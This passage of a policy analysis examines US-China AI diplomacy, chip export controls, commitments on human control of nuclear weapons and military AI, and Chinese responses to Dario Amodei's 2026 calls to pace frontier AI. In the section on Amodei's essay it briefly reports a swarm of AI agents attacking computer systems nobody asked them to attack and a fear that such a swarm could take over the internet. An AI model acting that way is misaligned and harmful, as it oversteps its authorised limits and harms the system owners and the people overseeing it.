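It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. EconoTimes wrote on 17 November that it was still due, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it. The Chinese commerce ministry did announce that its officials and their American counterparts had held a meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, so one might have expected a similar announcement if the AI dialogue had met. But He and Bessent may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without publicity, since Chinese media had given their September exchange only a sentence.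 There is no public sign that the two governments have exchanged testing methods or opened the incident channel.

### Chip relief as a demand

How much the talks reveal about China's priorities depends partly on how far Washington had eased its chip controls by the time they resumed. It had reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, but it had not lifted its controls on the best chips or the machinery to make them. Roytburg reports that looser controls were still one of Xi's top requests in September. But McGuire thought in May that the controls had large loopholes, because Chinese companies could rent American chips through cloud services or smuggle them through other countries. The rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting targeted cloud rentals. Chip controls remained unresolved after the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves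 Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

This sequence is hard to reconcile with a strict precondition. China came to Geneva seven months after Washington had tightened the controls, and three months later it agreed to a second round. In September 2026 it discussed AI while most of the controls were still in force, and in November Xi called for more communication on AI risks on the day new restrictions began. The order of events is consistent with Washington having granted the H20 and H200 licences in exchange for the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to hold in May 2026, but such an exchange would not explain China's participation in Geneva, for which Washington had conceded nothing.

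China may still have linked the talks to the chip controls more loosely, by attending but holding back anything useful until it received more chips. That would fit McGuire's description of Geneva. It would be more plausible if Chinese experts shared more about their tests after the controls were relaxed, or if Beijing turned down a specific technical exchange and cited the controls. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a good opportunity to find out.

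The demand is what one would expect from a state that values catching up above safety talks, but it is also ordinary bargaining. Governments under sanctions usually complain about them whatever the official subject of a meeting, and the Americans brought their own complaint to Geneva. By 2026 China also had good reason to think asking might work, since Washington had relaxed some of its controls. A Chinese negotiator who was deeply worried about AI safety would still have asked for chips, having nothing to lose by asking.

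The talks would be better evidence if China had been forced to choose. So far it has been able to keep both the dialogue and its demand, because nothing in the dialogue slows its laboratories. An offer of better chips in return for a verified limit on Chinese models would force a choice. If China refused to give up any of its progress even for better chips, the case for the parity hypothesis would be much stronger. McGuire considers a related bargain, in which Washington would loosen the controls, let China catch up and then rely on it to honour a safety agreement, but rejects this as a gamble on Chinese goodwill.

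## Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific limit on AI that China and the United States have both put in writing. It fits the parity hypothesis easily, since it left China free to develop any model it liked. But China had avoided the same commitment for at least a year, and the hypothesis does not explain why it would hesitate to accept a limit that constrained its AI development so little.

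### The wording

The agreement Presidents Biden and Xi reached at Lima consists of a sentence that appears in each government's own account of the meeting, and they signed no document. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders agreed that they should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same wording. In both accounts, the leaders also stressed that their countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly.

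Chinese state media varied the wording. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) inserted "instead of AI" after "human control", which readers of the other two accounts have to infer from the rest of the paragraph. Xinhua's correspondents Han and Yang, in a longer report for Chinese readers, included the nuclear commitment but left out the sentence on military AI. (Their Chinese is slightly ambiguous. It could also mean that the two countries should stand by an existing decision to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but the official English versions rule this out.)

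Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made modest claims for the agreement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he called it the first such statement by the two countries and said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried instead that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters. He distinguished risk reduction from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He said the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would uphold the agreement.

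### What the agreement leaves out

The Lima agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a small part of what a nuclear command system does. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists situational awareness, planning and force management among such a system's other functions. Suppose an AI system scans satellite data, reports incoming enemy missiles and recommends a counterstrike, and a president with eight minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. This would not break the agreement, because a human made the decision.

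Early warning is also where human judgement has mattered most. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Under the Lima agreement, either country could replace an officer like Petrov with software. RSIS warns that such software would have few real attacks to learn from and that an enemy might tamper with its training data. Officers under pressure might also trust it too much, because a machine's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's.

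For conventional weapons, the two leaders promised only prudence. A drone that chooses its own targets is compatible with everything they said at Lima.

There is also no way to verify the agreement. Inspectors would have to examine the software of a nuclear command system, which no nuclear power is likely to allow, and a government could change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

### Would it have changed any Chinese programme?

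By the checklist used here for other texts, Lima restricts only how AI is used. It doesn't cap capability or compute, or make it harder for Chinese companies to learn from American ones. China received no relief from export controls in return. Xi complained about the controls at the same meeting, and Washington tightened them the following month.

The United States gave up nothing either. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the Biden administration had already included its own prohibition in a national security memorandum in October.

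There is no public evidence that China planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The Communist Party keeps tight central control over its nuclear forces, and leaders who are reluctant to delegate a launch to their own generals are unlikely to delegate it to software. The most plausible exception is automatic retaliation. A country with a small arsenal might fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, and a machine that could respond for them would deter such an attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, which could send launch orders after the leadership was dead, although by most accounts a crew in a bunker made the final decision. But the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States by then, so weakness was evidently not the only reason to want such a system. China has mainly responded to its vulnerability by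 building more missiles, putting some on mobile launchers and developing an early-warning network. The Lima agreement restricts none of this. Nearly a year after the meeting, the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the UN criticized China for continuing its nuclear build-up "with no end in sight".

Lima is more like the hotline agreement that Washington and Moscow made in 1963, which restrained neither side, than the test ban they agreed to that year. The test ban stopped the Soviet Union, then the weaker side, from carrying out some high-altitude explosions that its weapons designers would have found useful. On the public evidence, Lima did not stop China from doing anything comparable. The test ban was also much easier to verify, because other countries can detect fallout from an explosion in the atmosphere but could not see a change to launch software.

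### Two years of reluctance

The United States, Britain and France committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons before China did, and in broader terms. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and advice, which the US-China statement in Lima does not cover.

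Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts how Washington then tried to persuade other countries to make the same commitment. It included the commitment in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it from the November version. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said that other governments thought the connection between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and that Washington did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block". She did not name those governments. Lawfare concludes that China was not the only one with reservations.

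Biden and Xi met in Woodside that month. American officials had hoped for an agreement on AI in nuclear command, or at least formal talks about it, but got neither. Sullivan was left to continue the discussion with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

Lawfare suggests several reasons for China's caution. The two countries had barely discussed military AI before. Washington had already bound itself, so it was offering Beijing nothing new in return. China may also have thought less of the proposal because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. None of these reasons depends on China being behind, since a leading state could be just as suspicious of a rival's offer.

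China's conduct at the international summits on responsible military AI was less consistent. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States were among more than 60 countries that endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, China did not endorse the final document, though the United States did. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted this "blueprint for action", pledging to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

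The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) overstates the case by suggesting that China had rejected a ban. The blueprint was not binding, and most of it dealt with other military uses of AI, so China may have objected to something other than the nuclear commitment. Still, the Seoul summit was an obvious opportunity to make that commitment if Beijing had been eager to do so.

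### What changed by Lima

Two months after Seoul, China made a version of the commitment. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had shifted, he replied that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside, and left the press to "fill in the gaps".

A change in the balance between the two countries can't explain this. In November 2024 China still trailed in AI, and the United States still had several times as many warheads. Neither gap had come close to closing since Woodside, let alone since September.

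The wording is a more plausible explanation. China declined a text in Seoul that covered "all actions" and accepted one in Lima that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the breadth of the Seoul text was the obstacle, China's position may hardly have changed, and Washington accepted a narrower text.

This could support the parity hypothesis. The United States has operated early-warning satellites for more than half a century, while China is still building its network and might want AI to help make up for the late start. A rule about "informing" decisions would then affect China more than the United States, and China would have accepted everything except the part that slowed it down. But this is speculation about Chinese motives, and the broader commitment would have hindered China little in any case, because it required humans to stay involved in early warning but did not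 forbid using AI there.

The occasion may have mattered as much as the wording. GZERO Media notes that the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. The meeting was Biden's last with Xi as president, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasized a smooth transition and Xi's readiness to work with Biden's successor. A concession that required no sacrifice would have suited that message. It also countered the bad publicity from Seoul, and Xi could make it as an equal of the American president rather than as one of 60 signatories to a text that American allies had drafted.

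The delay is consistent with the parity hypothesis, which only concerns limits that would constrain catching up, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. For a year or more, China put off accepting a limit that required it to give up almost nothing, probably because of distrust, wording or timing. If it refuses a limit in future that would require it to give up a lot, the same reasons might explain the refusal, and we would need further evidence to attribute it to what China would lose.

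### A Coruña and the UN votes

The third summit on military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration. This time neither China nor the United States signed.

Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that weapons should always remain under human control and that countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", presumably with the United States in mind. He also said that China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces but would not engage in an arms race.

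Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, gave an explanation of China's decision that comes very close to the parity hypothesis. In Geopolitechs' summary, Jin argued that the declaration did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had started early, and that China was catching up rapidly in military AI and needed room for its own research, development and deployment. This is some of the most direct Chinese testimony for the hypothesis, but Jin is a journalist at a city newspaper and may not have known the delegation's reasons. Jin also thought that Washington had stayed out to protect its lead. If a country that is ahead and a country that is behind both decline the same voluntary declaration, a country's position may better explain how it justifies declining than why it declines.

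Jin's argument does expose a weakness in the distinction between limits on use and limits on development. A rule against deploying autonomous drones, like a rule on nuclear launches, would still allow laboratories to develop the weapons, but few armed forces would pay for a weapon they could never use. A strict limit on the use of military AI could therefore slow a country's catch-up even if it didn't mention development. The A Coruña declaration was too general to have this effect, but a treaty might be specific enough.

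The UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI on 1 December 2025. The figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and RSIS is the source for China's abstention on the first resolution.

| Subject | For–against–abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | abstained | against | against |
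| Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | neither opposed nor abstained | against | against |
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | abstained | against | against |

The first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), took note of the Lima agreement and went well beyond it by demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies to that effect, but the Assembly cannot enforce either measure. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, still limited by great-power rivalry and uneven commitments.

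None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the text. The United States, Britain and France opposed it, although they had made a similarly broad commitment in 2022. They objected that it ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and RSIS reports that China abstained for much the same reason. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Nuclear powers with very different arsenals and AI industries therefore resisted the broader rule, which weakens the suggestion that China rejected the Seoul wording because it was behind in AI.

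The vote on the broader military AI resolution suggests that domestic politics can matter more than whether a country is ahead or behind in AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. A year later, under Trump, it objected that the new resolution might lead to a "global governance regime" for AI. In practice, the resolution mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva, so the United States had little to fear from it.

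China's abstention on autonomous weapons is consistent with a position it has held for years. In 2018 Chinese diplomats said they favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on their development. They also defined such weapons narrowly, as ones that nobody could switch off once they had started, so the ban would not cover most of the weapons an army is likely to want. This fits the parity hypothesis, which predicts that a trailing state will permit development while restricting use. However, China was still more accommodating than the United States, which opposed any new ban.

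### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi may have gone further than Lima when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The evidence is a television interview Bessent gave the next day, which Reuters reported. Neither government included any such understanding in a written statement, and in the official Chinese account Xi spoke only in general terms about keeping AI under human control.

Bessent gave differing descriptions of the understanding. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI. He also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

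Taken literally, the first version would affect weapons that already exist. Both navies have warships with guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would often be too slow, and neither navy is likely to give them up. The last version would require almost nothing, since thousands of people take part in any major operation. The understanding would matter most if it covered cases in between, such as a swarm of drones that selects and attacks its own targets, but Bessent did not mention any. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

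Bessent also had a reason to make the understanding sound substantial, since he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. His account may well be accurate, but an oral understanding that only one side has described is weaker evidence of China's position than Lima, where both governments published the same sentence.

He insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" over AI. If he is right, China's acceptance is no more informative than it was at Lima. But a serious rule on drones would affect the competition, because a drone that has to wait for a human is slower and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. It would also test the hypothesis in a field where China may be the leading state, since China makes most of the world's small civilian drones and could probably produce military ones in far larger numbers than the United States. If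 China refused limits on drones as firmly as the hypothesis predicts it would refuse limits on frontier models, being behind would seem less likely to be the reason for either refusal.

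## China's answer to calls to slow frontier AI

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies called for slower progress on frontier models, and Chinese officials, newspapers and scientists replied. Their replies are the closest thing so far to a direct test of premise 4, that China refuses limits that would slow its catch-up. Most were hostile, but many of the speakers objected to American chip controls rather than to a slower pace, and Washington never proposed one to Beijing.

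### What the companies proposed

Anthropic had already asked developers in June to coordinate closely enough that they could slow down or pause if the risks became serious, according to the Hong Kong Herald's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay published on 12 September. In January he had thought a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

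Amodei changed his mind because AI was speeding up the research that produces the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Under pacing, as he uses the term, companies would keep training models but take longer to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it well. He combined the plan's three steps, which need not come in strict order, with restrictions on China.

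| Part of the plan | Who would act | Type of limit | Effect on the capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company | frontier companies, starting with Anthropic | inspection only | little |
| Common standards and a limit on the rate of progress | companies in democratic countries | slowdown of the leading side | narrows it |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | the United States, its allies and China | open to negotiation | depends on the terms |
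| Tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools and distillation | the US government and American companies | slowdown of the trailing side | widens it |

The last row matters most for China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools out of China, and to act against chip smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures to slow China "enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). By his forecast, the plan as a whole would therefore restrain China more than the United States.

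American companies could slow down and the US government could tighten its controls without China's consent. Only the third step in Amodei's outline needed China's agreement, and he described it cautiously, as an attempt to coordinate "to the extent this is possible". He accepted that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. He later told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

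Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A company in that position has less to fear from a slower race than its competitors, and many of the Chinese respondents made the same point.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel proposing a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These steps slow only the leading side, so if they affected the gap at all, they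 would help China slightly.

### What the government said

Xi's answer is known only through Trump, who wrote on the day of their White House meeting that both countries wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". If this is accurate, both leaders turned down new limits, which would make it hard to attribute China's refusal to China being behind. But Trump had his own reasons for wanting that answer, and his phrase could also describe a mere lack of interest in new rules. In Shanghai in July and in Shenzhen in November, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, which a government can support at any speed of development.

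On 14 September, a journalist asked the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the essay. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. In Qi's fuller version, Guo also called on all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI. He criticised the essay's tone and its treatment of China, but did not say in either version whether China would accept a slower pace. Xi was due in Washington ten days later, so Guo had a good reason to leave the matter open.

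China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing technological hegemony in AI in response to American allegations that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that a ministry spokesperson made the remark on 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay. Castillo and Chan also connect the ministry's remarks with distillation. Some reports wrongly include the ministry among the essay's critics. Stan, for example, writes that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing hegemony.

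The ministry's statement is still useful evidence about a ban on distillation, which would also slow China's catch-up. The ministry rejected the idea, calling distillation a normal practice that American companies use too and promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It also offered constructive talks on AI risks on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. This is close to what the parity hypothesis predicts, since China resisted a ban but welcomed talks that would not slow it down. However, Washington was threatening a penalty, not offering a deal, and a country with no need to catch up would also object to sanctions on its companies.

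### State media and the experts they quoted

Newspapers were blunter than the ministries. In an editorial on 13 September, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Over the next three days the paper published two reports with comments from six Chinese experts, all critical of the American position.

Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecoms and technology policy, thought Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, attributed the restrictions to competition from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain from making AI sound dangerous, because governments then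 treat them as strategic assets and investors value them more highly. But Liu said people should take the long-term risks seriously, according to Global Times.

These objections mainly concern the terms of the proposed slowdown and the motives behind them. An expert who holds them could support a slowdown without chip controls if someone other than Anthropic proposed it.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, objected to the idea of a slowdown itself. He told Qi that anyone who is in front and struggling to stay there wants the others to slow down. His claim that leaders want limits to preserve their lead is the parity hypothesis applied to the side that is ahead. But the American government was also ahead, by its own account, and did not want a slowdown. Ma thought officials and companies shared the aim of preserving American dominance and differed only over the method. That explanation fits both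 a leader who wants limits and one who does not, so it cannot be used to predict which position a leader will take.

Ma also predicted that no company would slow down. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is weak evidence against this prediction, because the company kept developing AI in other ways and its American competitors had made no matching promise.

The Global Times is a poor guide to how much Chinese experts agree, because it chose whom to call and had already published its own verdict on the essay. Its reports do show which objections the authorities were willing to let foreign readers hear, and those objections were about containment. None of the six experts said that China needed more time to catch up before it could discuss limits, though Beijing might not want to disclose that reason even if it were the real one.

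### Huawei and Gao Wen

Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, came closer to giving that reason. According to *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026), he argued on 18 September that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks American ones reported and should build faster. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese laboratories took his advice. An Oxford researcher nevertheless agreed with his premise.

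Xu's argument and the parity hypothesis both link China's reluctance to its trailing position, but for different reasons. Under the parity hypothesis, a trailing state refuses limits because they would preserve the leader's advantage. Xu argues that it is reluctant because it has not yet built anything that frightens it. Both imply that China would become more willing to accept limits as its models improved. If Xu is right, however, American companies could make China more willing even if the gap stayed the same, by letting Chinese researchers examine dangerous behaviour in American models. Under the parity hypothesis, this would do little to make China accept a limit that kept it behind.

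The clearest rejection came at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei's second essay. Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and opposed restricting AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the South China Morning Post). *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chinese experts at the forum thought innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation.

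Gao's remarks are more important evidence than those of the newspaper's experts. He sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, and in 2018 he lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on the subject. He also directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has trained its own large models, so a slowdown would affect his researchers. His remarks are especially useful because he did not base his argument on the chip controls. If he meant what he said, he would oppose a slowdown even if Washington lifted them.

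But Gao's argument does not depend on China being behind either. A scientist who thinks that development comes first will presumably still think so once China has caught up. His remarks support premise 4, that China would refuse a slowdown, but not premise 5, that it would refuse because it is behind.

He did not speak for the government either. Xinhua, Beijing's main news agency, covered the forum on the same day and did not mention the argument over a slowdown. It quoted Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, on a shift from what AI can do to what it should do, and the city's justice secretary on the need to balance innovation with the public interest. The agency may have preferred the opening speeches to the panels. Still, Beijing could have used the report to announce its opposition to a slowdown.

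### Signs of interest in slowing down

Other Chinese statements point the other way. The Economist reports, for example, that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. Proposing a freeze on both countries would contradict the parity hypothesis, but proposing that only the US pause while China caught up would fit it. The diplomats may also have wanted only to learn how the Americans would react. The report does not make clear which they intended, and a diplomat can easily raise an idea in private and disown it later.

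Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both advise the government and have called for regulating AI and even slowing its development. Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* arguing that governments should be ready to halt the development of models with worrying capabilities. Neither they nor Gao can commit the government, but their views differ from his, which suggests that Beijing had no fixed line its advisers had to repeat.

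Some support for more caution also comes from business and the security services. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist who now invests for the Chinese firm Source Code Capital, said in late September that developers should put more effort into testing models "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities". Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) reports that he wanted this to start at once. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, called in an article for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. His article is weaker evidence than Zhang's remark, because such a system could consist entirely of domestic rules that don't limit how capable Chinese models become.

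We can't tell from outside which advisers the leadership listens to. In 1996 it overruled the weapons laboratories and signed the test ban, and a foreign observer who had heard only from the laboratories would have predicted a refusal. Gao is in a somewhat similar position, as an expert whose institution would bear some of the loss. His opposition shows that China would lose something from a slowdown, but not that the leadership would refuse one.

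### What China was never offered

Nobody with the power to offer China a mutual slowdown did so in September 2026. Amodei, Altman and Musk could slow their own companies, but they could not promise Beijing that the American government would hold their competitors to the same pace, let China inspect American data centres or change its export controls.

The US government, which could have promised those things, opposed the idea. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan report. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. He thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted to hold laboratories responsible for what they built, but he also wanted to stay ahead.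 So when Gao said that development was paramount, he was taking much the same position as American leaders, whose country was ahead. The dialogue that Trump and Xi endorsed later in the month dealt with risks and incidents, and neither side had to state its terms for a slower pace.

The chip controls make the replies even harder to interpret. The essay combined a request for cooperation with a plan to widen the American lead, a few days after American security agencies had publicly accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. Almost any government would have rejected that package, whether it was behind, level or ahead in some respects. China's rejection is therefore weak evidence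 of how it would treat a slowdown on equal terms.

Many American advocates of a deal assume the parity hypothesis is true. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, say that Beijing will not accept any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. This is plausible, and Chinese reactions to Amodei's plan are consistent with it. But nobody has proposed such an agreement to Beijing, or one that would let China catch up, so these reactions cannot show that permanent second place was the obstacle.

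### A clean test

A good test would begin with a written offer from Washington. The offer would have to state what level or pace of AI development both countries would be held to, how each could check on the other, and what would happen to the chip controls. The dialogue led by He and Bessent would be a natural place to present the offer, since that dialogue is already part of the trade talks.

China might refuse a single offer for several reasons, so Washington would learn more by varying the terms. The table shows how China would be expected to respond under each of three explanations, assuming it can verify American compliance.

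| American offer | If China refuses because it is behind | If China refuses because of the chip controls | If China puts development first in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling, controls stay | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Common ceiling, controls relaxed | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Equal slowdown, controls stay | refuses if it is gaining on the United States | refuses | refuses |
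| Equal slowdown, controls relaxed | accepts if the extra chips let it keep gaining | accepts | refuses |
| Freeze, controls relaxed | refuses | accepts | refuses |

The two most informative offers are the ceiling with export controls still in place and the freeze with the controls relaxed so that China can buy better American chips. If the parity hypothesis is right, China should accept the ceiling, as long as its laboratories could still reach it eventually under the controls, and refuse the freeze. If the controls are the real obstacle, it should do the reverse. An equal slowdown is a less useful test because the prediction depends on whether China is currently catching up, which experts dispute.

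Real answers would be harder to interpret than those in the table. Governments often reject a first offer in the hope of a better one, so an early refusal might only be bargaining. Beijing might also break off talks over an arms sale to Taiwan, as it did with the nuclear consultations in 2024. Washington's offer would also have to be credible, because Chinese negotiators would have little reason to reveal their real terms if they expected Congress or the next president to withdraw it.

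Even a complete set of answers from a single year would leave premise 5 partly open, because the hypothesis is about change. The best evidence would come from making China the same offer twice under similar controls, once while it was well behind and again when it had nearly caught up. If China refused a freeze the first time and accepted it the second, distrust and resentment of the controls could not easily explain the difference. Fear might explain it, because the later models would also be more dangerous.

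In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, proposes instead that the United States pause its own AI research first, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race on, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Such a pause would remove the suspicion that Americans want everyone to slow down except themselves. It would also test the parity hypothesis, which predicts that China would use the pause to catch up and start to bargain seriously only as the gap closed. However, Amodei has rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and neither Trump nor Johnson is likely to order one.

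Goldstein and Salib would instead have Washington threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual deal. That might produce an agreement, but it would spoil the test of the parity hypothesis, because China might sign only to protect its trade, and we would not know what it would have accepted without the threat.

A smaller trial would be much easier to arrange. Washington could propose that both countries adopt the rule Amodei wants in American law, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its next one. American laboratories probably rely more on AI for their research, so the rule should slow them more than Chinese ones and narrow the gap slightly. A trailing state that cared mainly about catching up would therefore have good reason to accept, as long as it could check that American companies were waiting. If Beijing refused without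 objecting that compliance was hard to verify, Gao's view that development comes first would seem to explain Chinese policy better than the parity hypothesis.

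## The size of the gap and the growth of engagement

Premise 2 is that China is behind in AI. The parity hypothesis also predicts that as China closes the gap, it will become more willing to accept limits that constrain catching up. Both claims depend on how large the gap is. Estimates for 2026 put Chinese models between a few weeks and nine months behind American ones, while the United States has at least nine times as much computing power as China.

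### Months of lag

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and counts the time since an American model first beat its score. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The gap was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. China was therefore at least eight months behind when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. In December 2025 no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was again about eight months.

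The nearest equivalent for 2026 is a comparison by Epoch AI, which found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and May. This is a reasonable substitute because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated a larger gap. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from exam marking to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then fitted a trend line for each country. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. In May, McGuire also put the gap at eight months but did not describe a method, so this may not be an independent estimate.

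Britain's AI Security Institute compared models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tests and found that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 cast doubt on these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general text ranking, and beat even newer American models at front-end coding. On those rankings China was only weeks behind. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk, who thinks China's safety worries may be performative, titled his analysis "China has caught up in frontier AI".

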